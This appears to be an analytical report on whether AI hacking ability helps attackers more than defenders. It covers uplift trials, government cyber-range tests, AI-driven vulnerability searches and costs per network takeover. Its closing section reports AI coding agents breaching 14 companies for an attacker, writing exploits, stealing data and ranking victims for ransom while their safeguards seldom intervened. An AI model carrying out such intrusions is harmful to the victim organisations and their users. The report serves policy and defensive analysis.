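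This is the most direct evidence against the precedent argument, but it only covers publication before a patch. The BlueKeep module came out after the patch, so the 98 days don't apply to it. The comparison is also between different flaws, so something other than publication could cause earlier attacks or slower repairs. A researcher may publish before the patch because attacks have already started or because the software's maker is slow to respond, and a flaw that is hard to patch may also be hard for customers to fix.

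Once a patch exists, defenders seem to do better on average. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* reports that they fixed half of the vulnerable systems in about a month, while attacks took two and a half months to reach half of the targeted firms. Only 6% of the exploited flaws published in 2019 led to attacks on more than 1% of organizations. However, this average advantage does not protect the slower half of organizations, and a single widespread attack, such as WannaCry, can do a great deal of damage.

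### How strong the precedent is

The precedent for publication is strongest when a researcher publishes an exploit for a flaw that already has a patch, includes advice on detecting it, and has good reason to think skilled attackers can already exploit the flaw. BlueKeep fits this description fairly well. Mimikatz also supports publication, but because an attacker had apparently already stolen the tool and defenders needed to learn about it.

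The case for release is much weaker for unknown flaws. The rediscovery studies give no reason to think attackers usually know about these flaws already, and the timing studies suggest that publishing exploit code before a patch helps attackers without speeding up repairs. For general-purpose tools such as Empire, the case for release is mostly a matter of judgment. Litvak documented wide use by attackers, and Bejtlich is probably right that the tools save attackers time and money, but nobody has measured how many more people they attack as a result.

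There is even less evidence on benefits. Testers find weaknesses with Metasploit, and organizations fix some of them. None of these studies counted those repairs or estimated how many break-ins they prevented, so the claim that defenders gain more than attackers rests largely on the experience of people in the profession. Their experience deserves some weight, since they see repairs that no dataset records. But many of them make or use these tools for a living, and investigators such as Thompson, who see the break-ins, have concluded the opposite.

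## Controlled tests: novices with AI, and AI agents alone

In 1998, seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of *Taking Stock*, thinks this was partly bravado, but in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) he uses the story to illustrate that doing that kind of damage took skill at the time. Ready-made tools then let people whom hackers mocked as "script kiddies" run attack programs without understanding them, and the number of potential attackers grew as the programs improved. Schneier argues that AI is widening the gap between skill and ability much faster, because models can increasingly break into systems with minimal prompting.

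Schneier also worries about who the new attackers will be. Any doctor knows how to poison someone and any bridge engineer knows where to put explosives, yet murderous doctors and engineers are rare. He thinks this is because their years of training also teach them a moral code. Someone who gets the ability from a machine skips those years. A commenter on the essay suggested that long training also screens people out, since supervisors fail students who seem dangerous and impulsive people seldom last that long. Both explanations are weaker for hacking than for medicine, because many hackers teach themselves, nobody licenses them, and skilled ransomware gangs operated long before AI models could hack.

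Another commenter objected that more unskilled attackers make no difference, because a defense that stops one stops them all. That is true when ten thousand people run the same Metasploit module against a patched machine, but not when each has help from something like an expert, who tries another approach when the first fails. Researchers have tested whether models can do this, first by giving them to people with little skill and later by letting them work alone.

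### A trial with 157 people

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at RAND that measured uplift in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted challenges that included breaking into operating systems and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Three of the challenges were attack chains, each a series of tasks that make up a complete attack.

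AI made little measurable difference. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither these differences in speed nor most of the differences in completion were statistically significant.

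A trial of this size could easily miss a real effect. If half of the participants were novices, about 40 novices had AI and about 40 did not, so the 18-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI gave novices no help on the easiest chain. It is much stronger evidence that the chatbots of 2025 could not enable people to complete a hard attack, because nearly everyone who attempted one failed.

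Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. A person who would once have given up in the first hour may now keep going, although persistence was rarely enough in this trial.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals made people less efficient, so the trial probably understates how much the same models could have helped without safeguards. This matters for open-weight models, because users can often train the refusals away.

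### The same challenges, given to an agent

RAND published the trial in May 2026 and, a month later, a second study that largely superseded it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model run commands on a computer. They used the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and model fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only minimally, to work around hung processes.

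Participants in the trial had eight hours, and even those with some security background mostly failed the harder challenges. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve them all. They also think unskilled people will very soon be able to break into many unpatched systems, if they can't already. A script kiddie used to need code from a skilled programmer, such as a Metasploit module, to exploit even a known flaw, whereas Claude Code writes and runs such code on request.

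RAND did not repeat the trial with novices, however. The researchers who typed the prompts knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognize a hung process. A real novice might give up or misread the output, although the researchers did so little that this probably matters less than it would with a chatbot. One model also got a head start from progress that a different model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. This suggests that an agent could do the same on a real system whose owner had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

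### Chatbot or agent, old model or new

RAND's second study differed from the first in two ways. One was that it tested AI agents, whereas participants in the first had used the AI as a chatbot. A person attacking a system with a chatbot's help has to describe the problem, copy the suggested command, run it, notice what went wrong and explain that to the model. A novice can fail at any of these steps, often by not knowing which line of the output matters. An agent reads the output itself and tries again.

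The models were also newer. The best ones in the trial dated from August 2025, and Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. AISI's measurements give a rough idea of how much difference six months made. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI measures length by how long the task would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every T months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

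2^(t/T).

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Other groups have found similar rates. Results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks. Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

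At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks a model can do grows by a factor of about 2.4 in six months. AISI ran the models as agents, so this figure reflects better models and not the switch from chatbots to agents. That improvement seems too small to explain why challenges that defeated nearly everyone for eight hours now take less than one hour, so much of the difference probably came from letting the model act for itself. This inference is rough, because a modest improvement can get a model past the one step where it used to get stuck. RAND did not run the 2025 models as agents or give people the 2026 models as chatbots, either of which could have separated the two causes.

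### Where experienced people gain more

RAND's trial gave tentative evidence that novices gain more from AI than technical people do, but results from Hack The Box, a company that trains security professionals, point partly the other way. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes the company's three-day competition, in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without them attempted 36 challenges. The best teams with AI completed challenges about four times as fast as the best without it. Lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. They often got stuck in loops, which the company blamed on poor oversight and unfamiliarity with the tools.

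Experts gained more in speed, but the field as a whole gained more in the share of challenges solved. Across all active teams, those with AI solved 3.2 times as large a share as those without. Among the top 5% of teams, those with AI solved 1.7 times as large a share (27% against 16%). Mid-level teams gained most on challenges of medium difficulty.

Unlike RAND, Hack The Box did not randomly assign participants to use AI, so the teams that brought agents may have been more capable or motivated to begin with. Its results also support the need for training, which the company sells. But a gain in speed among experts makes sense, because an experienced person can see when an agent is stuck and redirect it. Better agents need less redirecting, and RAND's second study used minimal supervision, so the handicap that slowed the weaker teams may already be smaller.

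The invented example of added harm assumed that AI let expert crews attack five times as often. The fourfold increase in speed makes that more plausible as far as the hacking itself is concerned. It doesn't show whether criminals would use the time they save to attack more, because a competition involves neither police nor a shortage of attack infrastructure, the two constraints that Murray and colleagues expected to hold attackers back.

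### Attacks on simulated networks

A hacking challenge usually tests one skill or a short series of them, but a real intruder has to move between machines, often over days, and recover from mistakes. AISI tests these abilities with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model attacks from start to finish. Ranges have become more informative as models master shorter tests. The longest task AISI used to measure time horizons would take an expert 12 hours, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt.

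The Last Ones, the first range that any model completed, simulates a company with about 20 machines on four connected networks. The model begins with access to one of the networks and has to complete 32 steps to take over everything, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, one of the models that did so well on RAND's challenges, averaged 16, so success on a set of challenges doesn't mean that a model can take over a network.

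AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and by which providers usually charge. AISI and the security company Irregular found that larger token budgets raise success rates, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains. AISI measures its time horizons with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task, so they understate what an attacker willing to spend more could get from the same model.

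OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, also in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, AI developers can't easily avoid creating that ability as they improve their models, whereas a programmer can decide not to write a Metasploit module.

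A later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, though it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release, so test results from launch may not apply to the model that customers later use.

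AISI had deliberately built a way in to these ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on December 1, 2026, describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route to compromise. This later result makes it hard to maintain that the models were only recognizing standard weaknesses, much as the 1995 scanner worked through its list.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The company has separate Windows environments for its corporate, management and research systems. Its defenses include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on each machine. The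 models started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login details. AISI told them to obtain the scrambled password, or hash, of the research environment's main administrator, and gave them no other guidance.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unbeaten for a lot longer.

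How the two Astra models attacked the network is as important as their success rate. They used knowledge of cryptography, network protocols and operating system internals to form hypotheses about the defenses, then designed experiments to test them. They also built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. It is the best evidence so far that a model can do an expert's work, and it occurred on a network that security professionals had tried to make hard to attack.

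However, an unintended router misconfiguration let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about moving through a hardened network but much weaker evidence about getting into one. AISI's next version of the range will test the two separately.

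Zero Energy was easier than a well-run real network in other ways too. AISI had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines had no patches from September 2026 or later. But the test also lacked several things that give real attackers more ways in: internet access, cloud services, an accumulation of old systems, and employees to trick. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the result as a minimum for what these models can do.

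AISI had OpenAI's safeguards switched off throughout, so the 12 successes mainly indicate what would happen if someone got around the safeguards, or if a developer published the files of an equally capable model. They don't show what a member of the public could do with the hosted model.

### The price of 20 expert hours

AISI's estimate of 20 expert hours for The Last Ones makes it possible to put a rough price on the labor a model supplies. If an attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so each success costs

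c / p.

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would bring the same run to about $425.

| Version of Mythos Preview | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost per complete takeover | Cost per expert hour replaced |
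|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tested | 3 in 10 | $425 | $1,420 | $71 |
| Later | 6 in 10 | $425 | $710 | $35 |

On these figures, the first version was cheaper than any expert who charges more than $71 an hour, and the later one cost half as much. The calculation assumes every run uses its whole budget, which overstates the cost of successful runs that finish early. It also assumes the human expert never fails, which makes the model look worse than it should. The largest uncertainty comes from the small number of attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, which would put the cost of a takeover between roughly $650 and $6,400.

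GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy in every attempt, at a median cost of $168. That is less than a quarter of the $710 that the later Mythos Preview needed on a weaker network. AISI has not published an estimate of how many hours Zero Energy would take an expert, so the cost per expert hour is unknown. If it would also take at least 20 hours, which seems likely for a harder network, GPT-6.2 Astra did the work for less than $9 per expert hour.

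A low price per run doesn't make a success cheap if the probability of success, p, is zero, because no number of runs will produce one. The same run cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Opus 4.5 before stalling, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

Saving time may matter more to an attacker than saving money. An expert would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to take over 100 networks like The Last Ones. The later Mythos Preview would do it for about $71,000, and the attacker could run many attempts at once. Irregular gives the example of a software company with 50 employees, which faces little risk of an expert intrusion mainly because experts have more valuable targets. The company loses that protection if a day of expert work costs a few hundred dollars and is available in any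 quantity.

Irregular also argues that a model doesn't have to do the whole job for this to happen. If it can do the steps that used to require a specialist, such as writing an exploit, a moderately skilled person can direct the rest. If so, the calculation above is too conservative, since it counts a run that completed 31 of the 32 steps as a failure.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the initial break-in, because The Last Ones begins after that point. It also leaves out the cost of choosing victims, renting servers that the police can't trace, and turning stolen access into money. A criminal group would still have to pay people for some of this work.

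### Tests without an opponent

Nobody was defending The Last Ones or RAND's challenges. Zero Energy had automatic protection, but no security team watched for alerts or removed the intruder. AISI also noted that its ranges did not penalize a model for actions that would trigger an alarm. Models could also try again after every failure.

An attacker may not get repeated attempts on a defended network. Five tries with a 30% chance of success each give an 83% chance of at least one success. But if the first failure alerts a security team that shuts the attacker out for good, the chance stays at 30%. This matters a great deal to an attacker who wants one particular company, but much less to a criminal who will take any victim, because 100 attempts at 100 different companies would still produce about 30 takeovers at the same cost each. Active defense protects against such criminals only if it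 also lowers the chance that a first attempt succeeds.

There is little evidence on how far defenders can lower attackers' success rate. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security company Alias Robotics, reports a test in which the company's automated defender closed network ports and changed rules during attacks. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setup. This is weak evidence because Alias Robotics sells such systems, and the range is too wide to be very useful. An attacker who used to succeed every time would pay less than twice as much per success at 55%, but would find the model useless at 0%. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but they warn that such tests cost far more and that the results will depend on the defenders' skill.

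These tests also measured only offense, while the precedent argument is about how much attackers gain compared with defenders. The ability to chain steps can also help a system's owner. When engineers at AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a shared computing system, one model found a five-step route that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens, and the engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. At that price, many organizations could afford to test themselves far more often than they do now, which fits the second premise of the precedent argument.

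Defenders who have the ability may still find it harder to use than attackers do. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One reason is probably that an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, while a company that lets an agent change its own systems could lose a day's business. The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts and, according to The Decoder, rated it excellent or good at detecting flaws but only mediocre at judging whether a command is safe to run.

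## Searches of real software for unknown flaws

The weakness in a hacking challenge is already known to somebody, so a model that solves the challenge may have seen the weakness described in its training data. Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview on real software partly to rule this out, since a model can't recall a flaw that nobody has reported. They also needed harder tests, because Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on most of their existing ones.

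Unlike Metasploit modules, both AI models and fuzzers can find unknown flaws. Fuzzers are among the best examples of the precedent, so this ability would be a poor reason to reject it if models did only what fuzzers do.

### How Mythos Preview searched

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an environment with no internet connection. Mythos Preview first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, and one that processed raw data from the internet might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then worked on one file each, starting with the highest-rated, so that they wouldn't all find the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues essentially asked each copy to find a vulnerability in the program.

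Each copy of the model read the code, guessed where it might fail, and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with an input to demonstrate it. Another copy judged whether the flaw was real and important. Human professionals checked the most serious findings before Anthropic reported them to the software's maintainers.

The search concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. These are easy to confirm because a standard tool detects them as the program runs. Human experts reviewed 198 reports and gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and a rating within one level in 98%.

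The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, so the average was a few hundred dollars per finding.

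Fuzzers missed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had already fuzzed heavily. The flaw causes an error only when a single video frame has far more subdivisions than any real video uses. Randomly generated videos would presumably almost never meet that condition, but a careful reader of the code can work it out. The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

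The third example, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, was much more serious because it let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote a working exploit for it with no human help after the initial request.

### Writing the exploit

Only the FreeBSD example involved a complete exploit. Many flaws let an attacker do just one forbidden thing, such as read a small piece of memory. Modern systems have several layers of protection, so an attacker often has to combine flaws to get through them all.

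Earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. These exploits worked on a test version of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a website's code away from the rest of the computer, so none could have taken over a real user's computer on its own.

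Mythos Preview also failed against some defenses. It found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them that way. When it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws.

The human experts that Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to write an exploit after finding a flaw. Mythos Preview wrote a complicated exploit for a publicly known Linux flaw much faster, in less than a day and for under $2,000. One example can't establish an average, but it was among more than 20 successes in 40 attempts on known Linux flaws.

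*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that this ability to build complete attacks worried Anthropic most and was a main reason for limiting access. Outside evidence supports this emphasis. In a June review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

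Some people had concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Epoch AI attributes this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

### A better model or a bigger budget

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. It found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organizations was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times the baseline in May.

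But spending had surged too. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for defenders, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. The security startup AISLE also found that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

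A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget. Anthropic came closest with a test on about a thousand open-source projects, in which each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious of five categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. However, Mythos Preview could cost five times as much to use as an Opus model, so if both used about as many tokens per run, Opus might have caused more of these crashes for the same money. Only Mythos Preview reached the most serious category, complete control of the program, which it did ten times.

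Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in searching for flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about severity. These could still matter a great deal in practice, since people have to check what a model finds.

### Firefox and curl

The two best-documented searches seem to support opposite conclusions. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that the latest version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla had found no type of flaw that humans could find and the model couldn't, and had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

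Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. High severity means that ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Mozilla bases its ratings on the type of crash and generally doesn't try to build an exploit, so a high rating doesn't mean that an attacker could use the flaw by itself. Most serious flaws in Firefox would still leave an attacker confined to the sandbox.

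Some of Firefox's defenses worked against the models. Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block a family of sandbox escapes instead of fixing them one at a time. Mozilla's logs showed the models repeatedly attempting these escapes and failing.

The other search covered curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installed copies. Its lead developer describes the outcome in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Someone with access to the model scanned about 178,000 lines of code and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one, of low severity, and classed three as false positives and one as an ordinary bug. Epoch AI counts all four rejected findings as false positives. The report also described about 20 bugs that were not security flaws, with few errors.

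The developer concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. But curl was an unusually hard target because other AI tools had already searched it over the previous eight to ten months, which led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. The developer also thinks that AI tools in general find far more flaws than traditional analyzers, and that projects that have never used them will probably find a huge number.

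Both results fit the idea that AI models are very good at finding flaws and that the first thorough search finds most of them. Firefox is a much larger program than curl, and Mozilla had been using AI at scale for only a few months. Mozilla, too, had found many unknown flaws with Opus 4.6 before it got Mythos Preview. The curl result is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview is not hugely better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools, but it doesn't show that AI adds little to fuzzing.

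### Results from the autumn of 2026

A later study, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), covers many more organizations. It compares large US firms that had access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. After the launch, the firms with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and twice as many that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

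The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the firms and the Chinese firms operate under different disclosure rules. Mosk also measured the effect of joining the program, which brought credits and attention as well as a model, so the study doesn't settle Epoch AI's question about spending. But the results make it hard to dismiss the spring's increase as trivial reports.

Mosk also examined whether attackers used the additional flaws. The share of disclosed flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. Much of this fall probably reflects more disclosures rather than fewer attacks, because the number of exploited flaws did not change in a related comparison with large firms outside China. The result is good evidence that disclosing more flaws did not lead to more attacks, but weaker evidence that finding them prevented any.

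Independent researchers who lacked access to Mythos Preview and had worked only on the participating firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. People who already knew how to find flaws therefore moved to code that Mythos Preview had not yet searched. This helps defenders when the researchers report what they find, but criminals have the same reason to move to that code.

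Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models find in open-source software. By November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94.2% of the reviewed candidates to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects in May.

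Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix. Reviewers prioritized the most serious findings, so the rate may not apply to the other 31,590 candidates. Almost two thirds of the flaws that Anthropic reported went to maintainers without an outside firm's check.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more skeptical. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, could link only 442 entries in the public catalog of flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of them. At the 2% rate that Kenna Security found for published flaws in general, attackers would have exploited about nine, but they have had less time to exploit these. The number would also be low if Anthropic told the maintainers first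 and they fixed the flaws in time. It doesn't measure how useful the same flaws would have been to an attacker who found them first.

In its other main criticism, VulnCheck mistook a rise in duplicate findings for evidence that other people were rediscovering the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. The number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, but in Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The increase means that Anthropic had been counting some flaws more than once.

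VulnCheck's case is stronger for reports that no human has checked. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, which sends a model's findings straight to projects that ask for them, because human review had become the bottleneck. By early November, curl had published 34 of these reports. Its maintainers had decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, accepted 6 as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other 9. About three quarters of the assessed reports were therefore wrong about security, though curl is among the hardest projects to search. The six accepted reports also show that curl still had undiscovered flaws.

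The same announcement cites the CyberGym benchmark, on which models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. These scores are limited evidence about finding unknown flaws. According to Epoch AI, the model is given a description of a past flaw and has to make the program crash, which is closer to reproducing a flaw than to discovering one.

In Google's analysis, flaws discovered with AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*). That might reflect what people ask the models to look for as much as what the models are good at finding.

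### How far the comparison with fuzzers holds

Carlini and colleagues point out that fuzzers became standard defensive tools even though attackers used them too. One reason is that a software maker can run a fuzzer on new code before selling it, while attackers usually have to wait for the finished product. When the maker finds a flaw, one fix can protect every customer.

AI searches share these advantages, and defenders already run them in much the same way. Mozilla built its AI search on top of its fuzzing systems and plans to scan each change to Firefox as programmers make it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) uses admission criteria similar to those of OSS-Fuzz.

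Mozilla also argues that better searches should help defenders more than attackers. When machines can find only some of the flaws that humans can, an attacker can spend months of expert labor on finding one that the machines missed. If a machine can find everything a human can, the attacker loses that advantage. Mozilla thinks that the number of flaws in Firefox is finite and that defenders can now find them all. That would be the late stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders miss very little, but Mozilla hasn't reached it yet. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, which might create flaws as fast as models find them.

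A fuzzer looks for crashes, however, while a model can also work out what the code is supposed to do. A mistake that lets someone log in without a password doesn't crash the program, but a model can identify it as a flaw because a login page should keep strangers out. Mythos Preview found several flaws of this kind. AI tools have also found places where curl's code contradicted its own comments or the rules of an internet protocol.

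This wider reach helps both attackers and defenders, but it makes false alarms a bigger problem, because no automatic tool can confirm this kind of flaw as reliably as a memory error. Maintainers have to investigate every plausible report, while an attacker can discard most of them and keep the one that works.

Models can also rate how serious a flaw is, whereas people using a fuzzer must do that themselves. Good severity ratings help an overworked maintainer decide what to fix first and an attacker decide what to exploit, so they do not obviously favor either side.

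The comparison between fuzzers and AI models is weakest for exploit writing. Defenders can fix a flaw without an exploit, as Mozilla routinely does, but attackers need one. A fuzzer doesn't write exploits, while a model like Mythos Preview can do much of that work.

This ability also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. In the FreeBSD case, Carlini and colleagues might have assumed that the system's protections made the flaw harmless if the model had not written an exploit that got past them. But exploits mostly help defenders decide which flaws to fix first, while attackers need an exploit to use a flaw at all.

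Finding flaws also takes less skill than it used to. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Public models can now help complete beginners with at least the search. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. Such a plugin is probably a far easier target than Firefox or curl, but easy targets are enough for an attacker who will accept any victim.

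## What has been seen in real attacks

In 2026, the owner of a hacked server discovered that the intruder was using it to attack other organizations. The owner copied the intruder's files before cleaning the machine, and the copies ended up with security researchers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes the files, which included records of more than 1,000 sessions with two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Because both agents had run on that server, the records included the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the models' reasoning. Most accounts of AI-assisted attacks rely on an AI company's statements or an investigator's inference, but OALABS could read the attacker's own logs.

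### One man and 14 companies

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an attacker who relied mostly on Claude. He preferred to give vague instructions such as "recon this" (reconnaissance) and let the agent do the rest. The agent examined the services a company exposed to the internet, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they had worked, and collected data and passwords. The files described in the article document break-ins at at least 14 companies.

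For each victim, Claude also wrote a report on how it had gained access and estimated what the stolen data was worth. In one session it ranked several companies by how much ransom they might pay. The models' safeguards seldom stopped him, and the logs of all those sessions contain only ten policy violations. The logs contain no proof that he made any money.

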